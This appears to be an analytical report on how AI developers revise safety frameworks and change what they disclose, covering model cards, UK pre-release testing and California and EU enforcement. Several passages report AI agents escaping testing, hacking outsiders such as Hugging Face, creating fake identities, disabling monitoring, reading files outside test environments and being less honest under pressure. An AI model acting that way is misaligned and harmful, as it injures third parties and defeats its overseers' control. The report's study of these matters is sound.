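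Across all twelve revisions, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share is 70% without changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others. Developers also added 173 new commitments, including 57 in Meta's revision and 26 in Anthropic's version 3.0, so a framework can get longer while its existing commitments get weaker.

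### Whether developers are quieter about weakening a promise

On the strict reading, developers said nothing about 70% of the changes that loosened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations.

One possible explanation for omissions from a change log comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan argued that when people specialise, nobody sees everything the organisation is doing. At an AI company, the people who write the change log might describe the changes they had planned and miss those that colleagues made to the sections on security or governance. This would leave gaps in the log, but there is no obvious reason for the gaps to favour the company.

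The second explanation is that organisations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from what they do in practice, as John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in the 1970s and Nils Brunsson did later. Such a company would publicise new safeguards and say less about the promises it had loosened. Zhu thinks the difference between 70% and 52% fits this explanation better.

The difference almost vanishes on the lenient reading, with developers silent about 33% of weakened commitments and 30% of strengthened ones. They therefore mentioned the subject about equally often in both cases, but were less likely to make the direction clear when they had weakened a commitment, using words such as "adjusting" and "sharpened".

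One revision also has a large effect on the result. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind clearly announced eight of the ten commitments it had strengthened and none of the six it had weakened. Excluding that revision cuts the gap roughly in half, with strict rates of 69% for weakened commitments and 59% for strengthened ones. The gap has the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but four of those seven strengthened four or fewer commitments.

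Developers also failed to clearly announce 62% of their new commitments, even though these are what a company concerned with its image would most want to advertise. Anthropic and Meta also openly announced their most consequential retreats. Inattention probably explains much of the silence, though a wish to look good may help explain why developers describe their retreats more vaguely than their improvements.

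Zhu does not infer intent from these documents, because they show what a reader could learn but not why the writers left something out. Change-log writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on. Stelling and colleagues add that a company can weaken its published commitments while its internal practice stays the same or improves.

In the eight revisions with an account, 78% of changes to existing commitments were weakenings, compared with 82% of the changes that were silent on the strict reading. The likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.52, or about 1.3, so the lack of a clear announcement is only weak evidence of which way a change went, and comparing the two versions is much more informative.

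### How reliable the counts are

A Claude model first coded the entries using rules Zhu had written. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one. Three repeat runs by the same model differed from at least one of the resulting codes on 249 entries, which Zhu re-examined. New instances of the model then recoded the disputed entries without seeing the earlier answers, and Zhu settled the remaining disagreements.

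No other person coded the documents, and Zhu knew the hypothesis while making the final decisions. All the models came from Anthropic, whose two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes in the main result. There is no evidence that the models favoured Anthropic, but a check by independent people, or by another company's model, would make the comparison between developers more trustworthy.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed closely with Zhu about whether a change was material and about its direction. They agreed much less about whether the developer had announced it, scoring 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial, and both the strict rate and the gap between weakened and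 strengthened commitments depend on that distinction. On this sample, the models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes.

The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries and reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate counts both kinds as silent, so it fell only from 67% to 64%.

The eight revisions come from six developers, and Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries. Banks or airlines may leave as much out when they summarise changes to their own safety policies. If so, the 64% rate would be better explained by how people write change logs in general than by anything specific to AI developers.

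## Cases where developers changed what they disclose

Developers also change what they disclose without rewriting any policy. They release a model without a model card, stop describing how they build their models, or stop showing models to an outside tester. Such a change is easier to interpret than a gap that was always there, because the developer's earlier practice shows that it could have disclosed the same thing again. But developers cut disclosure for many reasons, and the reason a developer gives is only one piece of evidence, along with what its rivals were doing at the time and what the developer did afterwards.

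### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and code. It cited "concerns about malicious applications", such as mass-produced fake news, and released a much smaller version instead. This was unusual at the time, as Google had released its leading language model, BERT, a few months earlier. OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had published their own replication of it.

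Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt, and OpenAI's creation of a profit-making arm a month after the announcement could suggest a commercial motive. But OpenAI had already written in its 2018 charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce how much research it published, so it did not invent that reason for this announcement. A company protecting a trade secret would also have had little reason to release the full model nine months later. OpenAI surely welcomed the attention, but its stated reason fits its actions better than the alternatives do.

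When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the model's size, its structure and the mix of training data. The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 left out all of these, as well as the hardware, the computing power and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. His admission is believable because safety would have been the more flattering explanation.

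OpenAI's rivals also began to disclose less. Google published the size of its PaLM model in 2022, but two months after the GPT-4 report it withheld the size of PaLM 2. OpenAI has not gone back to describing its leading models in detail, though in August 2025 it published the architecture of two weaker models whose parameters anyone can download.

OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 for a few months because people might misuse it. When it released GPT-4, it kept the model's design secret because rivals might copy it, and it still hasn't disclosed the design. But it also published a long system card describing GPT-4's risks, so it became more open about risks while becoming more secretive about methods.

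### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

This explanation has two weaknesses. Within days of the launch, Google opened the "experimental" model to everyone who used its Gemini app, so the label did not mean that few people were exposed to it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available, also had no card.

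Google's rivals had shown that a company could publish a card on launch day. In February, Anthropic did so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. But OpenAI, like Google, had also been late with a card. It took 23 days to publish one for deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports.

Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, and a fuller version on 28 April. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), calls the first version "light on details". But the model did not become generally available until June, so Google published about two months earlier than its stated rule required, most likely because of public criticism.

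The simplest explanation for the delay is that Google was releasing models faster than its staff could document them. Competition doesn't explain well why Google withheld the safety results, since Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing similar results without obvious harm, though it may explain why Google hurried to launch.

The criticism continued after the card appeared. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit, which Google denied. Those promises included openness with the public about safety testing, but no deadline for reporting on each model. Google's documents for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, were more thorough. According to Samadi, they define the danger thresholds and explain why Google concluded that the model had not reached any of them. Google also discloses in them that some of the scores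 for competing models came from the competitors, not from its own tests.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Two days later, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which were better at reasoning, and published a system card for them.

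The two releases make secrecy and lack of time unlikely explanations, because OpenAI had the staff to write a card that week and was willing to publish unflattering results about a stronger model. The explanation also agrees with a promise that OpenAI and other companies made to the White House in 2023. They said they would publish reports on significant new models, but the promise covered only models more powerful than the best then available.

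But OpenAI had earlier published a card for a model it did not consider frontier. In the first version of its February 2025 card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, then removed the sentence. Two months after publishing that card, it gave the same status as its reason for not writing one for another model. Either OpenAI had changed its rule or it applied the rule when convenient.

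A definition based on capability also leaves out much of what readers use a system card for. A cheaper or faster model may reach more people than the company's best one, and it may behave worse without being more capable. Soon after GPT-4.1's release, the researcher Owain Evans reported that it became misaligned more often than the older GPT-4o when he and his colleagues fine-tuned both on insecure code. Even if OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 created no new catastrophic risk, the company may have left its customers without information they needed.

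In May 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and published a web page of safety results for its models. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, explained that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3. This explanation was better than the original because outsiders could check both claims.

OpenAI continued to publish cards for small updates. Free Systems lists cards for GPT-5.1 in November 2025, GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 in March. If OpenAI had wanted to use the definition as an excuse to publish less, these minor versions would have been a good opportunity.

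### Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a model card. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, which had already led many people to ask how xAI tested its models. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticised the release, and Marks called it "reckless". Both worked for competitors, but anyone could easily verify their complaint.

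xAI did not publicly explain why there was no card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had results and chose not to publish them at launch. If the tests were less thorough than that suggests, it had little to publish. Outsiders could not tell which, and this was the practical cost of the missing card.

xAI published a card on 20 August, 42 days after the launch. By then it had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and European duties for new general-purpose models had taken effect on 2 August. The new duties gave companies more time for models already on the market, so they did not force xAI to publish that month. But a company preparing to comply would have had to start writing such documents anyway.

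xAI's disclosure changed when it later published a card for Grok 4. It had published none for Grok 3 in February 2025, so launching Grok 4 without one continued its existing practice. That practice is still evidence that xAI gave public safety reporting a low priority, because rivals had long published cards and xAI offered no other reason for not doing so, but it is not evidence that xAI had begun to care less. From September 2025 onwards, xAI published cards with its new models on the day of release, and Grok 4.6, in August 2026, was the first to have an extensive one.

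xAI was more open about another subject. In May 2025, after an unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, the company began publishing the standing instructions it gives the model. Those instructions cost almost nothing to publish and answered the scandal directly. Safety results take more work, and at that point fewer people were asking for them.

### Research papers at Google DeepMind

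In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former researchers described tougher vetting, and the newspaper reported a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that the company considered strategically important. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share discoveries that competitors could use or results that made Gemini look worse than rival models.

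Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. According to the report, one employee said the company had stopped a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. This suggests that the company wasn't withholding research only to make Gemini look good, since publishing that paper would have served that aim.

Competition explains the embargo well. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. By the time of the embargo, OpenAI had stopped describing its own methods. A six-month delay fits a competitive motive because a new technique loses much of its commercial value in that time. It fits a safety motive less well, because a dangerous discovery would still be dangerous after six months unless someone had found a defence.

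The obvious explanation for the reluctance to publish poor results for Gemini is reputation, because a rival gains no technique from learning that Gemini failed a test. If the former researchers were right, the company applied the same review process to papers that revealed techniques and papers that reported poor results, and people outside would have seen only that fewer papers appeared.

They would not have seen even that in safety research. The day after the newspaper's report, Google DeepMind published a 145-page paper on how it planned to prevent harm from very advanced AI. The company must have started the paper long before the story, so it was not a response. Its publication suggests that the restrictions depended more on a paper's commercial value than on its length or frankness. Google later published a technical report on Gemini 2.5 that described the model's general architecture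 and the type of chips used to train it, but not its size.

All this evidence about the restrictions comes from unnamed people, some of whom had left the company. Researchers who want to publish have a reason to resent vetting, and only the company knows how many papers it stopped. But seven people are harder to dismiss than one, and their account matches what other companies were doing openly.

### Muse Spark

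For several years Meta let anyone download the parameters of its Llama models. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in a July 2024 letter that this was good for developers, Meta and the world. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing new safety concerns. In spring 2026 Meta released Muse Spark but kept the model's parameters private, and said it hoped to open later versions.

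Meta also published far more about the risks of Muse Spark than it had about those of Llama 4. Its Llama 4 documents met one of the ten indicators for risks and safeguards in the 2025 transparency index. Samadi calls the Muse Spark report the most expansive single document in a comparison of reports from four developers. It includes scorecards, margins of error, tests of the model's behaviour and a log of changes, and Meta presents it as the evidence that informed the decision to launch.

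Meta thus began to publish more about its model while letting outsiders examine less of it. Researchers could download Llama 4, study its internal workings, remove its safeguards and repeat any test. With Muse Spark, they must rely on Meta's account for much of this. Samadi warns that a report this comprehensive can make readers confident before they understand the limits of its evidence, including how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

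The report and the closed release may have the same cause. Meta's case for launching depends on safeguards that reduce chemical and biological risk from probably high to acceptable. Those safeguards work only while Meta controls the model, because anyone who downloads the parameters can remove them. If Meta believed its assessment, keeping the model closed was the consistent choice.

Several commercial explanations fit equally well. Llama 4 had disappointed, and Meta had since spent enormous sums on new staff and computing power, which gave it more reason to protect the result. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all kept their best models private. Meta had also put its AI work under new leaders in mid-2025, so the people who chose to close Muse Spark were largely different from those behind Llama's open release.

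A legal requirement could explain why Meta published the report, but not why it kept the parameters private. California began requiring large developers to publish safety information about new models in January 2026, a few months before the launch. Meta could have complied by publishing far less, so the report's length may still reflect a choice. Meta has continued the practice, and Free Systems lists cards for three more Meta models in August and September 2026.

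Meta's priorities changed most clearly on openness, which it had promoted as a principle and then gave up for its best model. It is unclear whether safety also became more important to Meta, because closing the model served both its safety case and its business.

### DeepSeek's answers to its reviewers

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, with downloadable parameters and a paper on how it had trained the model to reason. The paper contained little about safety. In September, *Nature* published a revised version that added an evaluation of the model's safety and more detail about its training data. DeepSeek also disclosed that the reasoning stage of training had cost about $294,000, in addition to about $6 million for the model it built R1 on.

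DeepSeek submitted its work on R1 to independent reviewers, who asked for more information. According to *Nature*, R1 was the first major language model to go through peer review, so DeepSeek was not copying its rivals. It may have wanted scientific prestige, or a chance to answer the accusation that it had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, which it denied doing deliberately.

DeepSeek probably disclosed more about safety in September than in January because somebody who could refuse publication asked for the information, not because the company had started to care about safety. The episode is therefore better evidence of why the January paper disclosed so little than of any change at the company. It also did not lead to much wider disclosure, since DeepSeek met only two of the ten risk and safeguard indicators in the transparency index that December.

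### Mythos 5.1 and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations on 1 September 2026. Eight days later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test the model before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) notes that the institute had never before been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar American organisations did have access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute.

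The practice changed quickly. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 included the institute's tests of the model's hacking ability, but the cyber chapter of the later Mythos 5.1 card has no such tests.

Some early coverage implied that Anthropic was avoiding scrutiny, as in the headline of Ruberry (2026), *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Anthropic also had a plausible motive to avoid it. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that on 28 July it had noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test, and that it then found AI agents had acted against real people and organisations. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models made 19 attempts to hack outsiders, including trying to add malicious code to a public software project and creating fake identities.

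This incident could have led Anthropic to keep its next model from the institute, either for a bad reason, fear of another embarrassing discovery, or for a good one, a wish for safer test conditions, since the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. In August, however, Anthropic had said publicly that it looked forward to working with the institute to understand what had happened.

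#### What the missing test would have added

Anthropic did let other outsiders test the new model. According to the card, Anthropic gave METR access for ten business days to study how well the model could automate AI research. Two contractors, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, each sent more than 6,500 requests to try to get past the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version. The security company Gray Swan also attacked it with an automated system.

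None of this replaced the institute's work, because METR was studying a different ability and the other three were testing the filters. The card relies on Anthropic's own tests for the model's hacking ability without its filters. In one, the model wrote a working attack on part of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5.

An independent result would have been useful because people disagreed about what these scores meant. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, saying that the model was approaching the higher tier but had not shown new kinds of attack. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary, did not accept this and said the model probably belonged in the higher tier. It added that the label made little practical difference because Anthropic's safeguards were what one would expect for the higher tier.

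Anthropic had not generally become more secretive when it published the card. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that the model had exploited a flaw to read files outside its test environment. It also admitted that around half of its training environments for computer use had rewarded hacking or left openings for it. If Anthropic had been trying to avoid bad news about hacking, it would probably have left that out first.

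#### The White House's request

A better explanation emerged two weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report.

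There had been clues from the start that the US government was involved in deciding who could use Anthropic's models. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the government to expand access. In June the government had imposed export controls that stopped foreign users from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In notices on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic first describes Mythos 5 as unavailable and then says it has restored access for some US organisations with the government's approval. In July, Constantin (2026) had reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was choosing which companies could use new models.

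The request was not an order, so Anthropic could in principle have refused. But the government had recently cut off the company's foreign customers, and a refusal might have led to new controls. A company that valued the institute's tests highly could still have complied.

However, the Cabinet Office reportedly said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. If the White House's policy already covered every new model, either American officials had finished checking Astra sooner or OpenAI had been less cautious about the request. It is also unclear whether the White House made its request before Anthropic decided about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment.

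Bayes' rule shows how much the request matters even with these doubts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a request a careful developer would keep a model from the institute 8% of the time, and a careless one 40% of the time. A reader who began 50% sure that the developer is careful should then be only 17% sure. Now suppose there was a request, and that 85% of careful developers and 95% of careless ones would comply. The reader should then be 47% sure, almost the same as at the start. If the reader thinks there is only a 75% chance that the request came first, they should still be 45% sure. The missing test is therefore only weak evidence against Anthropic, because most careful developers would also have complied with the request.

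The White House soon reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give the institute early access. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep testing models before release. But *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as warning that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

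The reversal makes Anthropic's later choices more informative than its choice in September. If the company withheld a future model from the institute without a White House request, the decision would need another explanation, and fear of an unwelcome result would be a more plausible one than it was in September.

### Separating priorities from other causes

The best evidence of why a developer changed what it discloses is usually a fact that its stated reason doesn't explain, or a fact that would be surprising if a different explanation were true.

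| Change | Most informative fact | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 released in stages | OpenAI gave the full model away nine months later | Fear of misuse |
| GPT-4's design kept secret | The chief scientist ranked competition above safety | Competition |
| Late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | An older model already in general use had no card either | Release speed |
| No card for GPT-4.1 | A card for o3 and o4-mini followed within two days | A narrower definition |
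| Late card for Grok 4 | Grok 3 never had one | A long-standing low priority |
| Limits on Google DeepMind's papers | A six-month embargo | Competition |
| Muse Spark kept private, with a long report | New leaders, new laws and a new safety case all came first | No single one |
| Mythos 5.1 not shown to the UK institute | The White House had asked two companies to wait | Government pressure |

Competition is the easiest motive to identify, because it leads a company to withhold facts that rivals could use. It explains the secrecy about GPT-4's design and about new techniques at Google DeepMind, but not a late safety card or reluctance to publish a poor result for Gemini. When a company cites competition to justify withholding something that would not help a competitor, readers have reason to look for another motive.

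When a developer says a model has no model card because of the category it belongs to, readers can check that explanation against the developer's other models. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro had no card because it was experimental, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was generally available and had no card at the time either. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 had no card because it wasn't a frontier model. That explanation fit OpenAI's other releases better, but not perfectly, because GPT-4.5 had a card even though OpenAI had said it wasn't a frontier model either. OpenAI's definition of "frontier" would have been more convincing if the company had published it before using it to explain a missing card.

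Unlike the other explanations, a rushed release can be true alongside low priority. A company that launches before it finishes testing reveals something about its approach to safety, even if it sincerely says it was in a hurry. If the tests were finished and only the write-up was late, the company reveals only that it put launching on time ahead of informing the public. Google and an adviser to xAI both said that testing came before release. Readers could not confirm this on launch day, so both companies should have expected the less charitable interpretation.

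These cases don't show whether legal advice led companies to disclose less. No company cited it as a reason for a cut, and lawyers' objections rarely become public. The law's influence is easier to see when companies disclose more. xAI's first card and Meta's long report both appeared around the time new legal duties took effect, so they are weaker evidence that the companies had changed their views on disclosure than they would have been a year or two earlier.

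OpenAI's secrecy about how it builds its leading models and Meta's decision to keep its best model private are the changes most likely to reflect a real shift in priorities, because both have lasted and both involved something the company had publicly valued. But although both companies became less willing to share technology, they published more about risk at the same time, so neither change shows that the company had come to care less about safety. The late model cards at Google and xAI concerned safety more directly, but both companies published them within six weeks of launch, after public criticism. Their quick response shows that they cared what critics thought, but it doesn't show how much priority they gave to safety.

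## How legal duties and outside checks change the signal

A company that publishes a safety report because the law requires it reveals less about itself than one that volunteers it. Suppose 80% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones publish a report when they are free to choose. Seeing a report then quadruples the odds that its publisher is careful. If a new law makes everyone publish, a report no longer changes those odds. The public still learns more about the models, because careless developers now have to describe theirs too.

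Readers then need other evidence to tell developers apart. Some developers will publish more than the law requires. If 60% of careful developers and 15% of careless ones do so, the ratio for the extra material is again four. A few developers will break the law. If 1% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones fail to publish a required report, a reader who was 50% sure that a developer was careful should be only 9% sure after such a failure. But failures are rare, so readers mostly have to compare the quality of reports that all meet the legal minimum.

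### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, but they choose their own danger thresholds (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

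When developers covered by the law release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Bias and emotional dependence fall outside this definition, so what a developer publishes about them is still largely voluntary and can reveal more about its priorities.

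Developers must also disclose how involved outside evaluators were in the assessments. Before this requirement, a company that named no evaluators might have had none or might have chosen not to mention them. Now it has to say which, so it can no longer stay silent and be mistaken for a company with nothing to report, as Dye's managers could.

The rules on revisions and redactions are looser. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to list each change, so the silent revisions that Zhu counted could continue. It may redact documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the originals for five years. These requirements do not cover test results that the developer never included in the document.

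In Europe, the AI Act sets developers' legal duties, and developers can show that they meet them by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and most system cards include very little about that content. Under the Code, developers of the most capable models send the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

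| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Summary of training content, and in some cases summaries of the framework and model report |
| Regulators only | Summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of critical incidents | Full framework and model report, technical documentation on request, and reports of serious incidents |
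| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A thin public summary in Europe is weak evidence that a company did little safety work, because the AI Office may have a much fuller version. But Martino Lena points out that the Code lets developers decide what is relevant, so a company can comply while disclosing little. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the judgements developers must make while developing a model, such as when to stop testing. Developers would explain each decision, and readers could then compare companies and notice missing answers.

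### The price of a false statement

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose that under such a ban developers can exaggerate, but face larger penalties the further they stray from the truth. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* finds that senders in this position still exaggerate, and that readers allow for it. If most developers add 10 points to a safety score out of 100, informed readers subtract 10. That recovers the truth for most developers but makes a strictly honest one look worse than it is. Developers with true scores above about 90 can't add the full 10 points, so they all claim 100 and readers can't tell them apart. In a simple version of the model, doubling the penalties halves the exaggeration, so only developers above about 95 are still indistinguishable.

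California's penalties are small for companies of this size. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation and allows only the state's Attorney General to sue. That maximum is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties. Legislators cut it from $10 million late in the bill's passage, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under European law, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. In California, the embarrassment of losing a case would probably deter such a company more than the fine.

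A penalty for false statements can also make honest documents less candid. Suppose a safety team wants to write that a safeguard will probably stop 95% of attacks. A prosecutor may call the estimate misleading if it proves wrong, and the company gains no legal advantage if it proves right. A lawyer responsible only for legal risk would cut the sentence. Another late amendment to SB 53 reduces this problem by exempting statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. But the exemption also protects a company that sincerely underestimated a danger, and a cautious lawyer might still prefer not to rely on it.

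### Enforcement up to December 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026 and concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

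OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy but admitted having no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

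OpenAI did not conceal its interpretation, but it could have clarified the framework before it had a model that triggered the rule. Instead, it published the clarification in the release document, and that clarification allowed the release to go ahead. The dispute also shows a weakness in the law, which makes vague promises safer for developers than precise ones because developers write the promises that the state can penalise them for breaking.

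In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the state said the hack did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

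OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. This is weak evidence of candour, because OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which could have gone public itself. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had once opposed the law, so the request may reflect a real change of mind. But the extension would also have placed the same duty on Anthropic and Meta, which had disclosed similar escapes, so OpenAI, which already had to explain its own incident, had little to lose by asking for it.

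On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is seeking court orders, repayment of profits and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

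In Bonta's investigation, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, and readers of its reports could not have known whether that was all of them. The undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and Bonta's allegations are unproven. However, he also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, which would make it hard for anyone to check whether the undisclosed ones were minor.

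The suit also gives other developers a reason to be less candid. Bonta cites OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as a sign that it understood the danger. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Holding a company responsible for dangers it knew about is reasonable, but lawyers at rival companies may conclude that publishing such findings is risky. If other developers' cards become blander after November 2026, legal caution will be a plausible explanation.

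European enforcement is at an earlier stage. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrections. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The Commission can fine a developer solely for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so these answers are more credible than voluntary statements on the same subject.

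### System cards and securities filings

Anthropic's disclosures to investors are now subject to much stricter rules than its system cards. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) describes a securities filing of 2 November in which the company reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in future spending commitments. No comparable rule forces it to include unwelcome safety figures in a system card. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at that rate of revenue.

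Investors who lose money because of a misleading statement can often sue, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53. Companies also prepare their annual accounts under detailed standards, and independent accountants audit them. Readers can compare two companies' revenue because both had to count it in roughly the same way, but they can rarely compare two developers' safety tests like this.

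Securities law is also more precise about omissions. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure silence. Under the main anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over an omission that makes a company's statement misleading, but not over silence alone. Other rules list facts that certain filings must contain. Selective disclosure in a system card, such as publishing only the best of several scores, is more often like a half-truth than like pure silence.

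The stricter rules make only some parts of a filing better evidence of intentions. Companies must describe the main risks to their business, and a company that has warned investors about a danger is harder to sue for hiding it. Careful and careless AI developers would therefore both warn investors that their models could cause serious harm. Anthropic's warning about its own safety methods in the Mythos Preview card is better evidence than the same words would be in a filing, because the company had less legal reason to include it. Investors can also sue over misleading statements outside filings, so as AI companies raise more money from the public, their lawyers will have more reason to edit system cards.

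### What an outsider has to see

Accountants can vouch for a company's figures because they see records that investors do not. An evaluator can similarly check the redactions in a safety report and tell readers whether the missing passages change the conclusion, without revealing their contents. To do this, the evaluator needs the full text, the developer's reason for each cut, and the freedom to report their judgment.

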